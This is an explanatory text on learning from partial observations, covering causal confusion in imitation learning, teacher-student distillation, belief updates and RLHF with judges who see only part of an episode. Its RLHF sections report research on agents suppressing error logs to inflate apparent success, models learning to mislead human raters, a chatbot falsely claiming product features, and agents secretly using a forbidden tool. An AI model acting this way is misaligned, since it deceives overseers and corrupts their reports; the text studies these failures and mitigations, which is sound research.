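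The mistake gets worse over many rounds. Suppose one box holds a prize in 60 percent of rounds and the other in 40 percent, and the expert knows which is better and always opens it. A model that takes its first random choice as proof that the box is better will open the same box forever, however many frogs it finds, because the expert in the log never switched. Its first choice is the worse box half the time, so it averages 0.5 prizes a round to the expert's 0.6. After finding one frog, a model that follows the rule assigns a probability of 0.4 to its box being the better one, and opens it again with that probability. Its choices gradually settle on the better box. The paper's first example is an imaginary fast-food assistant that claims cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction, and then makes the same claim again.

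Applying the rule requires knowing whether the prize was placed before or after the choice, which the log doesn't record. Suppose an assistant waits for the expert to choose a box and then slips the prize into it. The log looks the same, with the expert opening each box half the time and always finding a prize. But now the model's choice also determines where the prize goes, so the correct prediction is 1.

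The problem disappears if the model has the same observations as the expert, because its choice then adds no information about the arrangement. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations are often detailed enough to effectively identify the task, which limits the harm. Suppose each pair of boxes has a label that names the right box 99 percent of the time. A clone that matched the expert's frequencies would open the labelled box 99 percent of the time and the other box 1 percent, finding the prize 98 percent of the time. It would still predict a prize every time, but it would overestimate its success rate by 2 percentage points instead of 50.

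### Seeing enough and relying on the wrong thing

A learner can also see everything it needs and still fail. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two models trained to imitate the same driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

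A model can learn the rule "do whatever the driver was doing in the last frame" because the rule is almost always right. Suppose the log has ten frames a second and the driver brakes twice in a minute. The rule is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is four frames out of 600. It is therefore right 99.3 percent of the time, even though a car that follows it will never start to brake.

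In the horn example, the car lacked an input it needed. Here the imitator does worse because it has an extra input, and removing that input fixes the problem. De Haan and colleagues tested this on several standard control problems by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. The clones that saw this action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clones with the extra input predicted the expert's actions on fresh demonstrations better than the other clones but scored lower in the game.

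The paper also reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that received the car's past positions had a better prediction score on fresh demonstrations than one that did not, 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision figures varied widely. A lower loss on fresh data can therefore be a sign that a policy meant to act by itself has found a shortcut.

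As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every subset. They then search for the subset the expert uses, either by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most or by trying the policies out and comparing their rewards. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches.

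The search assumes that the inputs include whatever the expert responded to and come as separate variables that the learner can hide one by one. It also needs an expert to question or a safe place to experiment. It would not help the car that has no side camera, because every subset of that car's inputs gives a reward of 0.5.

### History as an instrument and as evidence

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers logs with two kinds of missing variable. In its example, an airline's experts set ticket prices knowing about seasonal demand and coming events, which the log omits. Operating costs also change the final prices, but the log doesn't record them and the experts don't account for them. The learner should take account of demand, as the experts did, and ignore the effect of costs, which the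 experts never intended.

The effect of costs alone can badly mislead a clone. In the paper's simulation, a rise in costs lowers the recorded profit by the same amount and raises the price by ten times as much. Suppose the expert's rule is to lower the price by 1 for each extra unit of profit. Suppose also that profit is the sum of a part that earlier records predict, with a variance of 1, and a part due to current costs, with a variance of 0.25. By the slope formula for a missing variable, a clone fits

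−1 + 10 × (−0.25/1.25) = −3,

so it responds three times as strongly as the expert.

An instrument can correct this. It is a recorded variable that is related to the learner's input, is unrelated to the hidden noise, and can affect the outcome only through that input. Records from before the current costs arose meet these conditions. On days when these records predict one more unit of profit, the actual profit is one unit higher on average and the price is one unit lower. The costs average out, so the slope is −1.

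Shao and colleagues' algorithm, DML-IL, applies this idea with neural networks. One network learns to generate the last k steps from the earlier history, and a second learns a policy whose actions match the expert's on average over those generated steps. The policy also takes the history as input, so it can use past prices and profits as evidence about the demand that the expert could see. When the history leaves the demand uncertain, the best the policy can do is average the expert's actions over the possibilities.

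The method assumes that costs add to the price rather than multiply it, and that they are unrelated to the costs k steps earlier. The user must supply k and generally can't confirm it from the log. In the main tests, each method learned from 40 recorded runs of 500 steps. DML-IL did best in the ticket problem and on three simulated robots. In the ticket problem, ordinary clones did about as badly as a random policy and clones with access to the history did no better, so using the history helped only after the algorithm had dealt with the noise.

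A further test gave DML-IL values of k below the true value of 10. Scores were scaled so that a random policy would get 0 and an expert undisturbed by noise would get 1. With the true k, DML-IL scored 0.72 on the simulated robot Half Cheetah and 0.62 on tickets. With a k of 5, the scores fell to 0.35 and 0.32, and with a k of 1 to 0.09 and 0.07. The robot's scores stayed within about 7 percent of the best result down to a k of 6, but the ticket scores fell steadily as soon as k dropped below 10.

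Choosing a large k to be safe means relying on older records, which are a weaker instrument and contain less evidence about current demand. In the ticket problem with a true k of 20, DML-IL did little better than a method that ignored demand. The robot tests were also favourable in one respect, because Shao and colleagues rescaled the recorded positions so that the target's changing speed could be inferred from the history. The expert could see this speed, but it was missing from the log.

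Shao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the imitator's total reward can fall short of the expert's. This limit grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is of little use on long tasks. For a task of 500 steps with at most 1 point per step, it is informative only if the history almost perfectly determines what the expert saw, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the method is unsuited to some fields, especially healthcare, where hidden influences rarely just add to the action.

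### A compass in the wind

The graphical tests identify which inputs a policy can safely use, but they are slow to run on a task with thousands of steps, and small mistakes can build up over that many steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) addresses both problems. In its main example, an expert steers a four-legged robot through a maze in gusts of wind. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs.

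In the demonstrations, the compass helps to predict the expert's turns. If the wind then changes, the same readings go with different headings, and an imitator that trusts the compass turns into walls. In the diagram, the arrows are

reward ← wind → compass ← heading → action

Two arrows meet at the compass, so the path through it is normally blocked, but holding the compass reading fixed opens it. If the compass points east, for example, either the robot is facing east or the wind has pushed the needle there, so ruling out one explanation makes the other more likely. The test therefore excludes the compass, even though the compass reading is related to the heading the imitator needs.

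Tagor and colleagues assume that hidden influences fade within a few steps and that the diagram is the same at every step. This lets them run the test on a short window and reuse the result. For 2,000 steps, that takes seconds instead of more than four hours. They combine the test with four imitation learning methods. Cloning uses only the demonstrations, while the other three also train the imitator in the simulator. GAIL rewards behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's, SQIL gives a reward of 1 for recorded expert steps and 0 for the imitator's own, and IQ-Learn infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

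The table gives the percentage of successful runs, first with every input and then without the misleading sensor. For the humanoid robot, that sensor was a vibration meter disturbed by earth tremors.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6 | 0 → 77.9 | 0 → 74.1 | 0 → 90.7 | 0 → 84.3 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9 | 0 → 39.8 | 0 → 7.3 | 0 → 45.0 | 0 → 58.9 |
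| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 → 10.4 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 24.7 | 2.4 → 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 → 8.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 8.0 | 0 → 3.0 |

Removing one sensor made the difference between total failure and near-expert performance for the four-legged robot in the medium maze. In the larger maze, the clones tended to drift off the expert's path and could not return to it, while SQIL and IQ-Learn performed better. The last row is weak evidence because each imitation method had only 100 runs and the expert rarely succeeded.

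These large gains depend on how badly the wind disturbs the compass. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance to 15 percent of its original strength, GAIL did slightly better in the medium maze with the compass than without it, 80.5 percent against 76.6. SQIL and IQ-Learn lost only a few points by using the compass, but at half strength both fell to zero. The danger did not show up in training, because imitators with the compass earned about as much as those without it as long as the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations.

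The method also needs someone to draw the correct diagram, and a missing arrow can lead it to keep a harmful input. It would also fail if influences lasted longer than the window. Excluding the compass removes a misleading substitute for the heading but doesn't supply the heading itself. The maze strictly fails the test for exact imitation, but the robot can still find its way because its position, joint angles and velocities are enough to navigate by.

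### A teacher that sees the full state

Engineers who train robots in simulation can record everything the expert sees, because the simulator contains the full state. They first train a teacher policy that uses information such as exact velocities, contact forces and the shape of the ground, then train a student to produce the same actions from the robot's own sensors. The simulator provides the full state in every situation the student reaches, so the teacher can always supply the action it would have taken. According to *TAME-Nav* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, researchers widely use this approach for walking robots.

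The approach assumes that the student can work out the state, or nearly so, from its recent observations. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure the error in this assumption at each step as 1 minus the probability of the most likely state in the student's belief state. They prove that a student with correct beliefs falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps, on a scale where the highest possible total reward is 1. If the average error is 0.01 at each of ten steps, the student loses at most 0.2. Over a hundred steps the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the student can't lose more than 1.

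Randomness in the robot's movements makes the problem worse, because each disturbance makes the state uncertain again. In Song and colleagues' simulated walking tasks, as motor noise increased, students of informed teachers did worse relative to policies trained directly on the observations. Adding noise while training the teacher could produce a better student. One explanation is that such a teacher acts similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses them.

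When the student can't tell which state it is in, it learns an average of the teacher's actions. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that when the teacher also receives information about the future, the best student averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the futures that fit what the student can see. If the student outputs only the average action, it may do something the teacher would never do. For example, a teacher that knows which side of a parked lorry is clear might steer 20 degrees left or right, but a student that can't see past the lorry would average the two and drive straight into it.

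A more basic failure is that an informed teacher has no reason to look for information. Suppose the boxes with the prize and the frog have a small window, and looking through it deducts 0.1 points. The teacher knows where the prize is, so it never looks, and a student that copies it never learns to. The student earns 0.5 on average, although it would earn 0.9 by looking first. Song and colleagues describe this as a well-documented failure that requires more resource-intensive training methods.

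One response is to let the student keep learning from the task's reward after it has copied the teacher. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists this option and also recommends adding sensors where the student can't infer a fact the teacher relies on. The same difficulty arises in training language models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. It warns that the risk increases the more the extra information presupposes the solution, because the student may memorise the answer instead of learning to find it.

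Another response is to restrict the teacher. *RAIL* (2026) trains the teacher on a representation that contains only what the student could recover, and reports a smaller gap between teacher and student across several environments. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a study of agile walking robots, gives the extra information only to the critic, a network that estimates the value of the teacher's actions during training. The part of the teacher that chooses actions gets only what the student can infer. The teacher then learns more slowly and ends up weaker. In the box example, a restricted teacher would have to look through the window and would earn 0.9 instead of 1, but its student could also earn 0.9.

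## Learning from a judge who sees only part

People can often recognise a good result even when they can't demonstrate how to produce one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of results, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system learns a policy that maximises that reward. If the judges see only part of what the system did, the variables they don't see distort the reward it learns to maximise.

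Let s be the sequence of states in a whole episode, and let G(s) be its return, the total reward that a fully informed judge would give it. The usual model of a comparison is

P(judge prefers s to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number β measures how reliably the judge picks the better episode. If β is 1, an episode that is 2 points better wins 88 percent of the time. Since every difference in return gives a different percentage, enough comparisons reveal all the differences. These differences determine G up to an added constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

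Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a judge who sees only observations. The judge forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which episode s′ lies behind the observations o, and compares expected returns. If the same states always produce the same observations, a learner that applies the usual formula anyway will fit

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′),

where o(s) is what the judge sees of episode s and the sum runs over all episodes. The fitted return is therefore the judge's expected return given what was visible. It predicts the judge's choices perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind would not expose an error. It also gives the same value to any two episodes that look alike to the judge, which is state aliasing on the judge's side.

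### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The judge reads only the log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves nothing. The judge dislikes hidden failures slightly more than open ones, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

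Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a judge who sees a log with only the drivers thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Stopping there is worth 1 point and a hidden failure −5, so the judge values this log at the average, −2. An open failure is worth −4, so a hidden failure looks 2 points better to the judge than an open one.

| Plan after installing the drivers | True expected return | Expected return in the judge's eyes |
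|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third plan, although the second is better. It would avoid this only if the judge believed that the probability of a silent log hiding a failure was above 5/6.

But a suspicious judge causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the best plan is to stop. Stopping leaves a silent log, and a judge who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. The judge correctly values an open attempt at its expected return of −2.5 and values suppressing errors slightly lower, at −2.86. RLHF therefore selects an open attempt, which will probably fail and is actually 3.5 points worse than stopping. With odds this poor, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy.

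Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no such excess. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the judge. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and its true return is also lower. Suppressing errors raised the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5, while the open attempt reduced the underestimation from 5.4 to 0. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions.

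For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals the apparent return minus the true return. If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, this difference must be larger for it, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. This is the core of the theorem that when RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, at least one of the two failures must occur. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

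### Which rewards remain indistinguishable

Part of the problem is that the learner treats the judge as fully informed. But even if the designer knows the judge's beliefs and builds them into the fitting, the learner still can't distinguish two return functions if the judge's expected returns under them differ by the same constant for everything the judge might see.

In symbols, let B be the matrix that turns the returns of episodes into the judge's expected returns for each set of observations, and let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for single states into returns for episodes. A return function G̃ explains the judge's choices exactly as well as the true G if and only if

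G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is any constant. The kernel, ker B, contains the functions that average to zero under the judge's beliefs whatever the judge sees. The image, im Γ, contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term partial identifiability for the general situation in which several rewards are equally plausible given the feedback.

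The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, the judge's choices determine only their average value, which is 10. Rewards of 0 for a success with error logging and 20 for a success with suppression would fit those choices just as well, and an agent trained on these rewards would suppress errors. In a simulated test with an even chance of success, a learner that knew the judge's beliefs exactly still suppressed errors. When the chance was one in ten, the learner correctly stopped after the drivers, but the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attributed the result to luck.

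In their second example, modelling the judge is enough. An agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. By default, a success adds nothing to the log. A verbose option reports it at length, which annoys the judge, so success then adds only 4. If success and failure are equally likely, the default is best, with an expected gain of 2 points, compared with 1.5 for the verbose option and 0 for stopping after Python.

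Ordinary RLHF never produces the default plan, because stopping gives the same silent log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure. If the judge is 90 percent confident that silence means success, the trained agent stops after Python; if the judge is only 10 percent confident, it uses the verbose option. By the definitions above, stopping is both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although the agent does none of the extra work to impress the judge that the name "overjustification" suggests.

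Only the silent log is ambiguous here, and the other logs provide what is needed to interpret it. An open NumPy failure with Python installed and one without it differ by the value of Python, which we can take to be 1 point. Stopping after Python is then worth 1 point more than doing nothing. If the judge is 90 percent confident and values the silent log at 5.5, the value x of a quiet success follows from

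0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5,

which gives x = 6, or 1 point for Python and 5 for NumPy. The same calculation is impossible for CUDA, because no other log shows a success with suppressed errors on its own. In both tests of the NumPy example, the learner that knew the judge's beliefs chose the default installation.

### Is the judge rational?

The formula assumes that people compare expected returns and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't choose this way, but consider the assumption generous. They also give a case in which no rule for the judge's choices would lead the agent to learn the best of its three actions, C. That action usually produces a result that looks the same to the judge as B's, but occasionally it slips and produces A's. If the judge's choices favour the appearance of B's result, the agent learns B, which produces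 it every time. If they favour the appearance of A's, the agent learns A.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) fitted rewards to real people's choices in a small grid world. The model that assumes people add up the rewards in each clip, as in the formula above, performed poorly, partly because comparisons may not show whether every step carries an extra constant reward. Such a constant would be harmless in the installation episodes, which all have the same length, but in a task of variable length it could reward an agent for taking longer.

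### Does the designer know the judge's beliefs?

When there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the fitted return, though how small depends on the example. Suppose the judge in the NumPy example is 10 percent confident that silence means success and so values the silent log at 1.5. A designer who assumes 20 percent would solve 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × x = 1.5 and get 3.5 for a quiet success instead of 6. NumPy would then seem to add 2.5 points when installed quietly and 4 when installed verbosely, and the agent would go back to the verbose option.

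One source of such errors is a wrong model of how the world changes. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes how a wrong model distorts the beliefs computed from it, and how those beliefs then distort the learned reward.

The judge's beliefs may also need to change as the agent learns. Lang and colleagues show that if the judge knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the policy's apparent return would equal its true return. In the CUDA example with even odds, such a judge would recognise every silent log from an error-suppressing agent as a failure. It would value that policy at its true 3 points and prefer open logging, which is worth 3.5. But training keeps changing the policy, so the judge would have to know about every change.

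Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states in a complex task, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball. In an early experiment that they cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. A learner that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they had seen.

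This doesn't always remove the ambiguity. If a judge always believes that a robot has either both grasped and lifted a ball or done neither, the judge's ratings can't separate the value of grasping from the value of lifting, though the robot could do one without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that the designer can use a broader model of the judge, provided it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large pretrained model, but their paper is purely theoretical.

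### Does the learner see everything?

Lang and colleagues let the agent see the full state and the judge see only part of it. The agent doesn't need this advantage in their CUDA example, because it chooses whether to suppress errors before anyone knows whether the installation will work. An agent that saw only the same log as the judge could follow the same harmful plan.

They also assume that observations depend only on the state and not directly on the agent's actions, which rules out an agent that reports its own results. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops both assumptions. In its formal setting, the human and the assistant each receive their own observations, which can depend on either one's actions.

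### Evidence from people and trained models

Lang and colleagues' tests used a simulated judge whose choices followed their formula, so they check the mathematics but not how people behave. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks under time limits of, for example, 3 to 10 minutes. RLHF made the language models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming tasks. These judges lacked time to check the answers, so the result supports the theory only if we count what they could not check as unobserved.

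Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a case closer to a missing observation. A chatbot advised customers on three products and could see a table of the products' features that the customers could not see. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if their purchase lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. When the feedback came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the customers' average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did.

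Liang and colleagues addressed this by showing the judge a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. They used a language model to play the customers and judges during training, but a separate study with people also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction. The method can only correct for consequences that the simulation reveals. For instance, a judge who learned that CUDA was missing would still not know whether the agent had tried to install it.

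In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions. The models could look up the correct answers with a forbidden tool, but the reward depended only on the final answer. Use of the tool rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. The paper says deception approached 100 percent in all its tasks, but its results show that deception fell for two of the three models in a role-playing task. Hiding the process from the evaluator therefore doesn't always produce more deception, even when it makes cheating possible.

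### Giving the judge more information

If the log in the CUDA example also listed the agent's commands, every episode would look different and there would be no ambiguity. Full records take a lot of work to check, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments based on full information with many that take less work. They also suggest letting judges ask the agent about what the judges can't see, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that the answers reflect what the agent has learned.

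Li and colleagues give the full record to a second language model, which looks for deception, and use a third to check its accusations. Letting the second model learn during training too reduced the agent's use of the forbidden tool to almost zero, whereas use remained common when the second model did not learn. When the researchers removed one of the checks, a simple test of whether the quoted evidence appeared in the record, the agent used the tool almost every time.

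A judge can also have the necessary evidence and fail to use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asked language models to detect software agents that appeared to have completed a task but had not. In one benchmark, the judges saw the agents' calls to other programs. They tended to treat a long series of calls as a sign of success, even when every call only read data and the task required changing it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.394. When the researchers told it that read-only calls could not complete such a task, its score rose only to 0.537.

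More observations also can't replace knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained a model with a judge that rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused to answer 98 percent of new questions about them, a loss that overall accuracy did not reveal. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 percent. Training without a judge avoided this loss by rewarding the answer that most of the model's samples from before training agreed on.

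## Which missing variables can be recovered from history

A model can sometimes use earlier observations to recover a variable missing from the current one, as when it works out the ball's direction from the ball's last two positions. Whether this is possible depends on the sensor, how the hidden variable affects everything else, and what the agent has done so far. For the simplest systems, control theory has an exact test of whether the variable can be recovered.

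### The rank test

Suppose the ball can roll at any speed, and a noiseless sensor reports its position once a second. If the first reading is p and the ball's velocity is v, the second reading is p + v, so subtracting the first from the second gives v. Control engineers write the coefficients of p and v in each reading as the rows of an observability matrix, here (1, 0) and (1, 1). The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows we can pick so that none is a combination of the others. This matrix has rank 2 and there are two unknowns, so the readings determine both p and v.

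In the linear equations from the first section, the first row is C, and multiplying each row by A gives the next. With n state variables, every row after the nth is a linear combination of the first n. So if the rank is still below n after n readings, a longer history can't raise it.

A velocity sensor fails the test because both of its readings are v, so the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 1) and the rank is 1. Someone who watches only a car's speedometer can work out how far the car has gone but not where it is, however long they watch.

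A position sensor with an unknown constant offset b can also leave the true position unrecoverable. The unknowns are now p, v and b, and the first three readings are p + b, p + v + b and p + 2v + b. The rows (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) have rank 2, because the third is twice the second minus the first. The velocity is still recoverable, but two balls with the same velocity give identical readings if one is at 2 metres with no offset and the other is at 1 metre with an offset of 1 metre. A model can predict the readings without distinguishing these cases, but an agent that has to stop the ball before it hits a wall needs the true position. One reading from a second sensor at a known point on the track would determine b, much as arterial samples revealed the bias of the pulse oximeters.

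A change in the dynamics can have the same effect as a new sensor. Suppose a weak spring pulls the ball towards the zero mark, so that each second the velocity falls by 0.1p. The third reading becomes 0.9p + 2v + b, the rank rises to 3, and

first reading − 2 × second reading + third reading = −0.1p,

which gives the position and then the offset. The spring makes the ball's motion depend on where the ball really is, and the sensor can see the motion.

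The rank shows whether a variable can be recovered, but not how accurately. To get p from the formula above, we have to multiply by 10, which also multiplies the errors. If each reading is typically off by 1 centimetre, independently of the others, the position will be off by about 24 centimetres. More readings would reduce this error. A weaker spring would increase it, and with no spring the position can't be recovered.

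### Updating a belief

In a world with randomness, a history usually makes some states more likely than others without determining which one is true. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the tiger problem, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can give up 1 point to listen first, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

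The agent's belief state assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates it in two steps. It first predicts how the state may have changed,

b̄(s) = Σ T(s | s′, a) × b(s′),

and then reweights each state by how well it explains the observation,

new b(s) = O(o | s) × b̄(s) / Σ O(o | s′) × b̄(s′).

Both sums run over all states s′. The tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the first step changes nothing. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door and hears the tiger on the left, the probability of "left" becomes

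0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

After a second sound from the left, the belief is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 0.97. This changes the decision, because opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 points on average at a belief of 0.85 and about 6.7 at 0.97.

Each sound from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. The agent therefore needs to store only how many more sounds came from the left than from the right, not their order.

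This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If an echo in the corridor causes the same error every time, the second sound adds no information, and the belief should stay at 0.85. The state would then have to include the echo, like the offset of the position sensor.

### A state that is not on the list

The update also assumes that the list of possible states is complete. Suppose there is a tiger behind each door, and the sounds come from either side equally often. An agent that considers only "left" and "right" makes the same mistake as the earlier learner, which considered only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for a fair coin. If 55 of 100 sounds come from the left, which is within ordinary chance variation, the agent falsely concludes, at odds of about 34 million to 1, that the only tiger is on the left.

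The agent would probably act much sooner. If it opens a door as soon as its belief reaches 0.97, it will do so after four sounds on average, compared with 2.7 when there is only one tiger. That delay is hardly suspicious.

The belief update discards evidence that the agent's list of states may be wrong. It divides by the probability that the model gave to what the agent heard, which leaves only the comparison between the listed states. Suppose the agent hears 20 sounds, 10 from each side. The belief returns to 0.5, even though an even split has a probability of only about 1 in 4,800 if there is one tiger, whichever door it is behind. An agent that kept track of this probability would have a reason to doubt its list.

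If the agent had listed two tigers as a possibility with a probability of 1 percent, the same 20 sounds would have raised that to 89 percent. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, because the update only multiplies the existing probability. Listing every possibility isn't always practical, but including a few extra ones with small probabilities can help a lot.

### Summaries that name no hidden states

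An agent can describe its situation by predicting what it will observe, without needing a list of hidden states. In a predictive state representation (PSR), a test is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as listening and then hearing a sound on the left. The agent's state consists of the probabilities of a few such tests, chosen so that they determine the probabilities of all the others.

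One test is enough while the agent listens for the tiger. Let q be the probability of hearing "left" next. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, then q = 0.15 + 0.7b, and the probability of hearing "left" twice in a row is 0.0225 + 0.7b. Eliminating b gives

P(left, left) = q − 0.1275.

A learner could discover this relation from recorded sounds without knowing there is a tiger. In general, any world that a POMDP with n states can describe also has a PSR with at most n tests.

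*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to learn a PSR from data. The learner makes a table with a row for each history and a column for each test. Each entry is the probability of seeing all the observations in the history and the test, given the actions in both. The rank of the table is the number of quantities the learner has to track. For example, if the rows are the empty history and "left", and the columns are the same two sequences, the entries are 1 and 0.5 in the first row and 0.5 and 0.3725 in the second, so the rank is 2. If the sounds were pure noise, the last entry would be 0.25 and the rank would be 1, so the learner would not need to remember anything.

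A PSR learned from unlimited data predicts every future observation as well as the whole history does, provided the agent chose its actions without regard to what it had observed and kept returning to all parts of the world. But the learned numbers are some unknown mixture of the underlying state probabilities. As Shaw and colleagues point out, an engineer who later wants the agent to reach a particular hidden state therefore has no explicit state to assign the new reward to. Their method recovers explicit states from the PSR when each state has its own pattern of observations across a suitable set of actions, as in the tiger problem. It groups together states that share a pattern.

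Real summaries are rarely exact, and a good deal of theory concerns how much reward an agent loses by using an approximate one. An approximate information state is a summary that predicts the next reward and the next value of the summary almost as well as the full history does. For probabilistic problems, Subramanian and colleagues proved in 2022 a limit on the loss from planning with such a summary. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of the error in the predicted reward and the discounted error in the predicted value of the next summary, where γ is the discount factor.

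Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10. If the predicted reward is off by at most 0.01 and the next summary is predicted perfectly, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2. If the probabilities for the next summary may also be off by 0.01, the value of the next summary may be off by 0.1, and the limit rises to 2 × (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1)/0.1 = 2. Small errors in predicting the next summary therefore raise the limit much more than small errors in predicting the present reward. These limits hold only if the errors stay this small for every history and action, which a low average training loss does not guarantee.

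*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) uses a version without probabilities. It compares the set of outcomes possible given the history with the set possible given the summary, and requires every member of each set to be within ε of some member of the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that the loss from planning with such a summary is also bounded, but its learning experiment is a toy problem, and it leaves the choice of neural networks for realistic tasks to later work.

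The simplest summary is a window of recent readings, like the four screens that the Deep Q-Network received. The mathematician Floris Takens justified this method, now known as delay embedding, in 1981. He showed that if a smooth system without randomness has a d-dimensional state, then 2d + 1 equally spaced readings from a single sensor determine that state, for almost every choice of system and sensor.

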